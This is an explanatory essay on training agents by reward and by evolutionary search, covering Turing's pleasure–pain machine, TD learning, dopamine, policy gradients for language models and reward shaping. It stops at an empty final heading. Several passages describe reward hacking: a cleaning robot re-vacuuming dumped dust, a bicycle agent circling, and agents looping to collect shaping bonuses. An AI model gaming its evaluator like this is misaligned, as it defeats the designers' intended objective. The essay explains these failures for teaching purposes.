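# Training agents with pleasure-like rewards and evolutionary search over action sequences

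## The basic ideas of training by reward and by selection

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes a situation, chooses an action and so affects what it observes next. Examples include chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and language models that run commands on a computer. Engineers can rarely write down what an agent should do in every situation, but they can often write a program that scores its behaviour and use a training procedure to find behaviour that scores well.

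Agents can be trained in two broad ways. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number after it acts, which makes that behaviour more or less likely to recur, much as pleasure and pain do in animals. An evolutionary search generates many candidates, scores each of them and builds the next round from the best. Both ideas predate computers that could try them. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that learns from pleasure and pain signals and also treated evolution as a kind of search.

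### A cleaning robot and its score

For a robot that vacuums a flat, the state is everything about the robot and the flat that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how full its battery and bin are, and where the dust lies. The robot observes only part of this, through a bumper, a camera and a dust sensor. Its actions are to drive forward, turn, switch the suction on or off, and dock. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into an action, and today it is usually a neural network. Many policies are probabilistic, so at a certain doorway the robot might turn left seven times in ten and right the other three. The probability of taking action a in state s is written π(a|s).

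A reward is a number that the agent receives during training and that rates the last step or outcome. Suppose the robot earns one point for each gram of dust that passes its sensor. A move that earns nothing now may still lead to a very dusty room, so training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over time with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose vacuuming the hall earns 3 points immediately and nothing afterwards, while driving to the bedroom earns nothing for two steps and 5 points on the third. If γ is 0.9, the bedroom has a return of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, which is higher than the hall's 3. If γ is 0.7, the bedroom's return falls to 2.45, and the hall becomes the better choice. The designer's setting of γ can therefore change which room has the higher return, even when the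 flat and the dust stay the same.

An evolutionary search ranks its candidates by a corresponding number called fitness. Fitness can be the run's total return or anything else someone can compute at the end of the run, such as the floor area covered in an hour minus a penalty for collisions. The evaluator is whatever computes the reward or the fitness. In this example it is a small routine that reads the dust sensor, but it could also be another model or the owner pressing a button.

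The owner wants a clean flat, with the vase unbroken and the cat left in peace, but has probably never written all of that down. This is the intended objective, and the evaluator's score is a proxy for it. The designer chose to count grams of dust because, in ordinary use, collecting more dust means cleaner floors. But a robot that tips its bin out on the carpet and vacuums up the same dust again will outscore one that cleans the room once and stops. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Scoring the dirt visible to the camera would remove that incentive, but it would not reward the robot for cleaning under the sofa. Switching from reward to selection would not help either, because both methods push behaviour towards whatever the evaluator computes, and the intended objective affects training only as far as the proxy reflects it.

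### Changing one policy or choosing among many

Training by reward adjusts a policy while the agent acts. If the robot turns left at the doorway, finds dust and collects its points, the training procedure raises the probability of turning left there from, say, 0.70 to 0.72. If the robot had found a bare floor, the procedure would have lowered that probability. Many versions of the method base each adjustment on the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it had predicted. The final policy is the sum of many such adjustments. Because each adjustment applies to particular choices in particular situations, the procedure can learn from part of a run. When a reward comes late, it can be hard to determine which earlier choices deserve the credit.

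An evolutionary search can improve a sequence of actions without anyone knowing why some sequences do better than others. Suppose a designer represents a robot's cleaning run as a list of 200 moves. The search starts with 50 random lists, runs each one in a simulator and records how much dust it collects. It discards the worst 40 and replaces them with copies of the ten survivors, changing a few moves in each copy at random, then repeats the cycle. Each list of 200 moves produces only one score, so a good move in a bad list is discarded with the rest. The result is also a fixed sequence, so the robot will hit a chair that someone has moved into its path. A designer who wants the robot to react can run the same kind of search over policies instead.

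### Turing's pleasure–pain machine

Turing reasoned that because much of a child's training consists of rewards and punishments, two input lines, one for pleasure and one for pain, might be enough to organise a machine whose behaviour is at first largely random. In his terms, the machine's *situation* is its configuration at a given moment, and its *character* is the set of rules that, together with the inputs, determines what it does next. Pleasure tends to fix the character, and pain tends to disrupt it, so that settled features change or become random again. Today the character would be called the policy and the teacher the evaluator. "Situation" corresponds only loosely to "state", since Turing meant the machine's internal configuration, not the condition of the world around it.

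"Pleasure-like" describes a reward signal's role in training. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) defined a reward as a signal that makes the events leading up to it more likely to be repeated. The term leaves open whether the machine feels anything, and Turing noted that his definitions "do not presuppose any feelings".

Turing's worked example is the P-type machine. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, describe it as a modified Turing machine, an idealised computer that steps through numbered situations according to a table. The P-type has no tape to write on, and its table starts out largely incomplete. The table specifies a visible act for each situation, but for some situations it does not specify which one comes next. In a machine with N situations, the two possible successors to situation s are the remainders of 2s (alternative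 0) and 2s + 1 (alternative 1) on division by N.

Each open entry is marked U for uncertain, T for tentative or D for definite. When the machine reaches a U, it picks 0 or 1 at random, writes the choice into the table as T0 or T1, and acts on it. On later visits it follows the entry already there. A pleasure stimulus turns every T in the table into a D, and a pain stimulus turns every T back into a U.

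Turing's small example has five situations. Pleasure and pain govern the entries for situations 1, 2 and 3, whose visible acts are A, B and B. In situation 4, with act A, the choice depends on a sense line, an ordinary input that the teacher sets to 0 or 1. In situation 5, which this run never reaches, it depends on a one-digit memory. Starting in situation 3 with every open entry at U, the machine goes through these steps:

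| Moment | Situation | What decides the next step | Next situation | Visible act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | U, draws 0, becomes T0 | 1 | B |
| 2 | 1 | U, draws 1, becomes T1 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 3 | T0 | 1 | B |
| 4 | 1 | T1 | 3 | A |
| 5 | 3 | T0 | 1 | B |
| 6 | 1 | T1 | 3 | A |
| 7 | 3 | T0; then pain resets both entries to U | 1 | B |
| 8 | 1 | U, draws 0, becomes T0 | 2 | A |
| 9 | 2 | U, draws 0, becomes T0 | 4 | B |
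| 10 | 4 | Sense line at 1 | 4 | A |
| 11 | 4 | Sense line at 1 | 4 | A |
| 12 | 4 | Sense line at 0 | 3 | A |
| 13 | 3 | U, draws 1, becomes T1 | 2 | B |
| 14 | 2 | T0 | 4 | B |

Two random draws trapped the machine in a cycle, which an observer would have seen as BABABA. The machine could not have left the cycle on its own. The pain stimulus ended it by erasing both entries and forcing new draws. The stimulus did not indicate what to do instead. With even odds on each draw, the machine had a one in four chance of returning to the same cycle.

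A badly timed reward can also do serious harm under these rules, because pleasure makes every tentative entry in the table definite, whether or not that entry had anything to do with what pleased the teacher. If the teacher had applied pleasure at moment 5, both entries would have become definite. The machine would then have alternated between situations 1 and 3 forever, because pain cancels only tentative entries and no sense line acts on those two situations.

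### Why the training disappointed him

Turing wanted to train a P-type machine into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given a program for it. He suggests about 1,000 situations for the machine, and reports that he succeeded on paper after adding an external memory of 2³² binary digits. He calls the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike how people teach children.

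Turing first let the machine run for a long time under continuous pain while he varied the signals on some of the sense lines. Constant pain cancels tentative entries as they appear, so the machine kept choosing at random. After recording its visible acts for some thousands of moments, Turing had enough data to work out which situation it was in at any time. Further observation showed which situations the sense lines and memory units affected, and by then he had reconstructed the machine's table. He next worked out which definite entry should replace each U. He used pleasure and pain for their intended purpose only at the last stage, when the machine wandered through its situations while the teacher punished wrong choices and rewarded right ones. Turing advised punishing irrelevant choices too, to keep the machine from getting stuck in a ring of irrelevant situations.

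So the rewards copied a finished design into the table, one entry at a time. Copeland and Proudfoot judge that the experiments failed as a search for general teaching methods, since this method required considerable intelligence from the trainer. It is as if the owner of the cleaning robot had reverse-engineered its controller, written out the correct policy and then entered it with the reward button. A trainer who already has the completed table hardly has a proxy problem, because he can check every choice against it, but reward training is attractive precisely when nobody has such a table.

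Copeland and Proudfoot also give a technical reason why later training algorithms did better. These algorithms adjust numerical connection weights, or some equivalent, in small steps, so they can approach the desired behaviour smoothly. Copeland and Proudfoot make this point about another of Turing's designs, a network of on–off switches, but it also applies to the P-type table, where an entry flips and cannot change by a small amount, such as from 0.70 to 0.72.

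Two years later, Turing still called his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He had also identified a limit that better technique would not remove. If the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, Turing argued, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments applied. He gave the example of a child who must discover the text of a poem by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess. He concluded that a learning machine also needs "unemotional" channels through which a teacher can give orders in a symbolic language. Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, identifies the P-type's sense lines as such channels.

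There is modest evidence that the P-type rule can teach a machine when no trainer has worked out the table beforehand. The best comes from *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, in which Rouly describes a simulation of 255 "mice" that each had to follow a scent to food in an enclosure. Most failed to learn how to survive, but three adapted and were still going at about 20,000 movements, compared with a mean of 2,870. Their stored tables showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not explore. A control group of 255 that could smell the food but had no learning mechanism failed to survive. Unlike Turing's machine, Rouly's mice drew on a library of ready-made behaviours, and pleasure for them meant the reduction of an artificial drive such as hunger.

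### Turing on evolutionary search

The 1948 report covers selection much more briefly, in a few sentences under the heading "Intellectual, Genetical, and Cultural Searches". Turing proposes that problems requiring initiative mostly have the form "find a number n such that…". Finding a program to do a given job also has this form, because programs can easily be matched with whole numbers. Trying the numbers in order is impractical, since the right one would normally lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. People instead use intellectual search, such as looking through possible proofs, and communities pass on techniques. Evolution is a search for a combination of genes, "the criterion being survival value". Turing thought its remarkable success gave some support to the idea that intellectual activity is mainly search. He did not explain how a machine might run a search of this kind, but he described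 the two parts any such method needs, a space of combinations and a criterion for judging them.

The 1950 paper comes closer to describing a procedure. Turing wrote that nobody should expect to design a good "child machine" at the first attempt, so the experimenter should teach one, see how well it learns, then try another and compare. He likened the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. The scheme combines both methods, using rewards and punishments to train each machine and selection to choose among designs.

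Turing also preferred random search to systematic search. His example is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81, and counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, whereas random guessing would take about 149 tries on average. His preference therefore rests on a different case, in which there are many satisfactory answers and a systematic search might start in a huge region that contains none. He believed that learning was like this, and he noted that evolution cannot search systematically because it cannot keep a record of the combinations it has tried.

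Turing expected the experimenter to be much faster than nature, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. But he wrote in the same paper that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He was referring mostly to the later stages of a machine's education, so an experimenter might still understand the initial design well enough to improve it deliberately. Without that understanding, the experimenter can only make random changes and compare their scores.

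## How rewards and punishments change an agent's behaviour

Turing's pleasure signal strengthened useful and useless choices alike. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) had already described a more selective rule in animals, called the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation and satisfaction accompanies or closely follows one of them, the connection between the situation and that response grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to respond that way again. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

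Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. He also warned that what satisfies an animal may harm it, and gave excitement, overeating and drunkenness as human examples. The psychologist Eliot Hearst stresses that learning was a mechanical process in Thorndike's view, in which reward stamps in a tendency to respond and the animal never comes to expect anything.

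Expectation is easier to study in classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov described. The experimenter pairs a neutral cue, such as a sound, with something that already matters to the animal, such as food, until the cue alone triggers a response such as salivation. The food comes whatever the animal does, so the animal can learn only what the cue predicts. In operant conditioning, which Thorndike studied with cats in puzzle boxes, the outcome depends on what the animal does, so it can learn how to act. An artificial agent can learn both to estimate the value of each state, which is the return it can expect from that state, and to improve its policy.

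### Learning from errors in prediction

Suppose a rat has learned that a light signals food. An experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows. The rat continues to treat the light as a signal for food but learns almost nothing about the sound, even after many pairings of sound and food. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) says that the discovery of blocking ruled out the idea that closeness in time is enough for learning. Because the light already predicted the food, there was no prediction error from which the rat could learn about the sound.

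The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 turned this into arithmetic. After each trial, the prediction moves part of the way towards what actually happened. The model updates once per trial and has no account of time within the trial. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the agent corrects its prediction after every step. The TD error is

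δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the return from state s, r is the reward on this step, s′ is the state in which the step ends, and γ is the discount factor. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the same return, made one step later and with one more piece of evidence. The agent then moves its old estimate towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent can make this correction immediately, without waiting until the run ends to learn the actual return.

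Suppose a cleaning robot always goes from the hall to the bedroom and then to its dock, and receives a reward of 1 only on the last step. The run ends at the dock, so its value stays at 0. The values of both rooms also start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

| Episode | δ on leaving the hall | New value of the hall | δ on leaving the bedroom | New value of the bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
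| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.3375 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

In the first episode the robot learns nothing about the hall, because the bedroom still has a value of 0 when the robot enters it. In the second episode the bedroom has a value of 0.5, so the error on leaving the hall is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and half of that gives the hall a value of 0.225. The hall gains value because it leads to the bedroom, even though the robot never receives a reward for leaving the hall. With more episodes, the hall's value approaches 0.9 and the bedroom's approaches 1.

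Credit moves back only one state per episode here. In a row of ten rooms, the first room would keep its value of 0 until the tenth episode. Many versions of the algorithm speed this up by keeping a fading record of recently visited states and correcting all their values after each error.

### The dopamine signal

A signal very like δ appears in the brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers had already linked to reward. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a reward of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made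 a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light.

The TD error fits all of these observations. Unexpected juice gives a positive error, fully predicted juice gives an error of zero, and missing juice gives a negative error. In the robot example, with the bedroom at its final value of 1, a missing reward would make δ equal to 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The light produces a burst because the monkey cannot predict when it will come on, so its arrival raises the reward the monkey expects. The burst at the juice returned when the juice came half a second early or late, and firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late.

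The match was incomplete, since Schultz and colleagues saw these responses in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons. But many laboratories have since found similar signals in other species and tasks. Dudhabhate and Costa describe causal evidence from an experiment in which researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure. The rats learned about the cue they would otherwise have ignored, as expected if the extra dopamine acted as a prediction error.

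The main recent challenge to the prediction-error account comes from researchers who think that a reward prompts an animal to look back and work out which cue reliably came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) compared the two accounts in eleven tests on mice. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response to the sugar should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but it rose in every mouse. Another test lengthened the delay between a cue and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. Discounting should have lowered the cue's value and therefore the dopamine response to it, but the response did not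 change significantly, even though the mice learned the new delay.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the TD account. They taught mice that one odour led to water 75% of the time, then added water on trials that had previously been blank. In one group, the extra water came without warning, and licking and the dopamine response to the original odour fell. In another, a different odour signalled the extra water, and licking held steady while the dopamine response fell much less. The original odour preceded the same share of all rewards in both groups, so a simple backward-looking account predicts the same result for both. A TD model can explain the difference if it gives a value to the waiting time between trials. Unsignalled water raises the value of waiting, so the original odour brings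 less of an improvement.

That defence depends on an assumption about how mice represent the gaps between trials, and the backward-looking account can also be defended with an extra assumption. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that two odours leading to the same water may come to share a representation in the mouse's memory, which would protect the original association when the second odour signals the extra rewards.

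Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, reported a result that is harder for the standard model to explain. One group of mice heard a tone followed by sugar about once a minute, and another group about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn that the tone predicted sugar, and the second needed 8.8. Total training time was about the same, so nine out of ten of the frequent pairings had added nothing. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. An engineer could reproduce this by raising α when rewards are further apart, but the TD rule itself does not make α depend on the time between rewards.

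Dopamine may also signal more than errors in predicting reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no reward value. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new framework that will either substantially improve the TD account or replace it. The bursts and dips are well established, but researchers disagree about what they mean. Their disagreement doesn't affect the use of TD learning in artificial agents, because engineers use it for its results, which include master-level play at backgammon.

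### Changing the policy directly

An agent that estimates values still needs a way to choose actions. An agent can also learn from rewards without estimating values, by changing the probability of each action according to how things turned out. Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* describes MENACE, an early machine that learned noughts and crosses this way. It consisted of 287 matchboxes, one for each position that the opening player could face. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a possible move. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position, tilted it, and played the move shown by the colour of the first bead to reach the front.

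After the game, the operator updated every box the machine had used, adding three beads of the chosen colour after a win or one after a draw, and removing the chosen bead after a loss. Michie thought later moves usually deserve more credit, so he started the later boxes with fewer beads. The first box started with four beads for each of three moves, so one extra bead raises a move's probability from 33% to 38%. In a late box with one bead for each of three moves, an extra bead raises it from 33% to 50%.

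Michie later simulated the machine on a computer. This version instead compared each result with a running average of past results, because a draw is good for a player that usually loses but bad for one that usually wins. Researchers now call such a reference level a baseline.

A policy gradient applies the same idea to a neural network, which has no separate box for each situation. After the agent takes action a in state s, the training procedure changes the network's weights, written θ, by

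Δθ = α(G − b)∇ log π(a|s)

G is the return that followed the action and b is the baseline. The last term, the gradient, is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of the chosen action fastest. The weights move in that direction if the return exceeded the baseline and in the opposite direction if it fell short, with a step size proportional to the difference. Ronald Williams published a general version of the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

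Suppose the robot at the doorway turns left with probability 0.70, and a single weight, the log-odds of turning left, controls the choice. Let α be 0.1, the baseline 3 and the return 5. If the robot turned left, the log-odds rise by 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the probability of turning left rises to about 0.71. If it turned right, the log-odds fall by 0.1 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the probability of turning right rises from 0.30 to about 0.33. The less common action causes a larger change, which compensates for the robot trying it less often. If both turns always earn 5, the changes cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.06 equals 0.3 × 0.14.

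For the same reason, subtracting a constant baseline does not change the direction of learning on average, but it does make learning much less noisy. If turning left earns 102 and turning right earns 100, a baseline of 0 makes every update a large push towards whatever the robot just did, and the small advantage of turning left shows up only after many runs. With a baseline of 101, turning left gives +1 and turning right gives −1, so every update favours turning left. Many systems use a learned value V(s) as the baseline and the TD error δ in place of G − b. Schultz and colleagues suggested that dopamine might both correct predictions and guide the choice of action in animals.

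### One score for a whole trajectory

Language models can learn by the same method. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When a model works as an agent, its trajectory runs from the task description to the end of the job. The trajectory may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and commands, mixed with the output of the programs the agent runs. An evaluator often gives the whole trajectory a single score, such as 1 if a repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

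The model's probability of producing a particular series of tokens is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The policy gradient therefore multiplies the gradient of every term by the same number, G − b. Training normally leaves text returned by tools out of this sum, because the policy did not produce it.

The baseline can be the average score from repeated attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath*, by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, introduced this approach in 2024 as group relative policy optimisation, and developers of several later reasoning models adopted it. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. The average score is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above the baseline and each failure 0.25 below it. The original method also divides these differences by the spread of scores in the group and limits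 how far one update can move the policy.

After a successful attempt, the update reinforces every token equally, including those the model spent searching the wrong folder. It also makes a correct diagnosis of the bug less likely if the attempt containing it failed. The method relies on these errors averaging out over many tasks. A correct diagnosis should appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so it should become more likely overall.

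### When the learning itself goes wrong

Learning can fail even when the reward measures exactly what the designer wants. In the simplest case, the agent never finds the reward. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until then, every return equals the baseline, G − b is zero, and the policy does not change. The same thing happens when a language model fails all eight attempts at a task. Designers can start with tasks the agent sometimes solves, or add bonus rewards for partial progress, though these bonuses can also mislead it. Language models have an advantage because they learn from human text first and so begin reward training with some chance of success.

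Delay makes learning harder even when rewards are common. Thorndike illustrated this with four boxes whose doors open 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds after a cat turns the button. He expected the cat to learn fastest with the first box and almost certainly never with the last. He also wrote that an electric shock loses most of its effect if it comes 10 or 20 seconds after the act. An artificial agent can store a record of everything it did, but it still has to find out which actions affected the reward. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze and reaches the dead end many steps later. Discounting adds a further difficulty because, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after 50 further steps adds only about 0.005 to the value of the current state.

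Rewards can also strengthen actions that did nothing to earn them. Thorndike noticed that a reward tends to strengthen the most prominent part of an animal's behaviour. A cat that happens to push the button with its nose while busily clawing at an opening will be slow to learn to push the button. For his 1948 paper *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*, B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Most of them developed odd routines, such as turning in circles or thrusting their heads into a corner of the cage. Skinner concluded that food had by chance followed these movements and strengthened them.

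In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment and recorded when each movement occurred. Most of their birds were pecking shortly before the food arrived. The more varied movements came mainly earlier in the interval, when food was not due, so accidental reward was a poor explanation for them. Pecking looked more like what a pigeon does when it expects food, which would make it largely a product of classical conditioning. Skinner's experiment is therefore weaker evidence for accidental reward than its fame suggests.

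Artificial agents have the same problem when a policy gradient credits every action in a run with the result of the whole run. The gains and losses of a useless action cancel out over many runs, but in a small sample chance can make the action common. Once the agent performs it in every run, the training procedure has no runs without it for comparison and cannot remove it. A harmless habit may then persist indefinitely unless something such as a penalty for each step discourages it. Schultz and colleagues describe a related difficulty with any single error signal: an agent that cannot tell which stimulus caused the error may learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

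An agent also learns only about actions it tries. Michie let his simulated learner play against an opponent that moved at random, and in neither of two runs did it reach perfect play. He thought the rewards and punishments were almost certainly too strong, so the program reached "premature conclusions" that it never entirely unlearned. A policy that chooses one action with probability 0.999 will try the alternatives about once in a thousand visits, and may take far longer to discover that one of them is better. To prevent this, designers can make the agent act at random some of the time, or reward it slightly for varying its choices. Both remedies reduce performance somewhat, because the agent will sometimes pass over the best action it has learned.

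Punishment makes this worse because it steers the agent away from an action without indicating a better one, as with Turing's P-type machine. If an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third is right, punishing the first might cut its probability to 0.2. If the other two share the freed probability in proportion to their current values, they rise to 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent now favours the second action, which is also wrong.

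A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. If a cleaning robot loses a point for every collision and has not yet learned to find dust, standing still gives it the best return it has seen. It stops exploring and never learns that it could clean without hitting anything. Thorndike's 1911 law treated reward and punishment as having equal and opposite effects, but he abandoned this view in the 1930s, after experiments in which reward strengthened responses much more reliably than punishment weakened them.

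## Extra rewards for progress and how they mislead

If an agent never stumbles on the reward at the end of a long task, its designer can reward it along the way. Psychologists and engineers both call this shaping, but they use the word differently.

In psychology, shaping means rewarding successively better approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recall in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that Skinner had to reward any movement towards a lever to train a rat to push it. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then only if it also goes near the slippers, then only for picking them up, and finally only for bringing them.

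Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that shaping in reinforcement learning more often means adding a bonus to the reward the task already provides. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the bonus. Designers often set F before training and don't change it afterward. An agent can then keep collecting the same bonus for as long as the run lasts, whereas a dog that kept walking in and out of the closet would soon stop getting treats for it because its owner would have raised the standard.

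### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards while heading towards the goal on one side of each circle and received no penalty while heading away on the other.

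A smaller example shows how circling can beat finishing. Suppose an agent starts at A, two steps from the goal, and B is one step from the goal. Reaching the goal earns 3 and ends the run, other steps earn nothing, and γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step closer and charges nothing for a step back. An agent that goes straight to the goal earns 1 on the first step and 1 + 3 = 4 on the second, so its return is

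1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever earns 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy therefore never reaches the goal. Even a single detour increases the return, because going to B, back to A and then straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.81 × 4.6 ≈ 4.73.

The designer could solve this by making the goal worth 4, which would raise the return for finishing to 5.5. But the reward needed depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 50, and the goal would have to be worth almost 49 to beat it. Without discounting, no goal reward is large enough. In Klassen's version of the problem, the goal is worth 100, each step gives a reward of −1, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back earn 1 in total, so an agent that can repeat them forever will eventually collect more than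 any fixed reward for finishing.

Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. They gave the agent a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and let each episode last up to 10,000 steps. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at the task, as it learned to repeat a cycle of moves that earned the bonus instead of heading for the goal. A designer who checked only the early episodes could have concluded that the bonus was working.

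Rewarding a useful subgoal can cause the same failure. Parr describes a robot footballer that earns a reward for scoring and a bonus for getting the ball. The robot may learn to vibrate against the ball, touching it again and again, and never try to score.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The bicycle would have had less reason to circle if driving away from the goal had cost as much as driving towards it earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general theorem along these lines. The designer first assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually reflects how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

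F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding this bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof comes from adding up the bonuses over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with later bonuses discounted as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later potential, so after T steps only two terms remain:

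γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The first remaining term is zero if the run ends in a state with zero potential. It also shrinks to zero if the run continues forever, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. In either case, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because agents rarely find the exact optimum.

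In the example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that A has a potential of −2, B has −1 and the goal has 0. The bonus for moving from A to B is 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Moving from B to the goal earns a bonus of 1, and moving back from B to A costs 0.8. The returns from A are:

| Reward | Going straight to the goal | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 2.7 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each step closer | 4.6 | 5.26 |
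| Plus the potential-based bonus | 4.7 | 2.0 |

The potential-based bonus raises both returns by exactly 2, which is −Φ(A), so finishing keeps its lead of 2.7.

Parr mentions that people sometimes leave the discount out of the formula. In the example, the agent would then earn 1 for each step closer and lose 1 for each step back, but looping forever would still earn it about 0.53, because each bonus comes one step before the matching penalty. This does no harm here, but the theorem no longer applies. A similar problem arises if runs can end in several states with different potentials. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) then remains in the sum and acts as an extra reward for ending in one state instead of another.

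Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy in at least one task, so it may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe.) Other bonuses can still work well in some tasks, as the simple bonus in the example does once the goal is worth 4. In a second experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible, with a bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This ordinary bonus did less damage than the one on the grid, since an agent that repeats a rewarding cycle forever may also be keeping the pole up.

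Ng and colleagues suggested basing potentials on distances or subgoals. In one of their test problems, which Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The agent gets roughly 0.8 units closer to the goal per step, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

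In another problem the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. If n is the number of subgoals it has completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. With t at 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent cannot get the same increase twice, because the state includes a record of the flags it has collected. The robot footballer's bonus could work the same way, with a higher potential whenever the robot has the ball. Losing the ball would then reduce its reward by about as much as getting it back would add.

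### Limits of the guarantee

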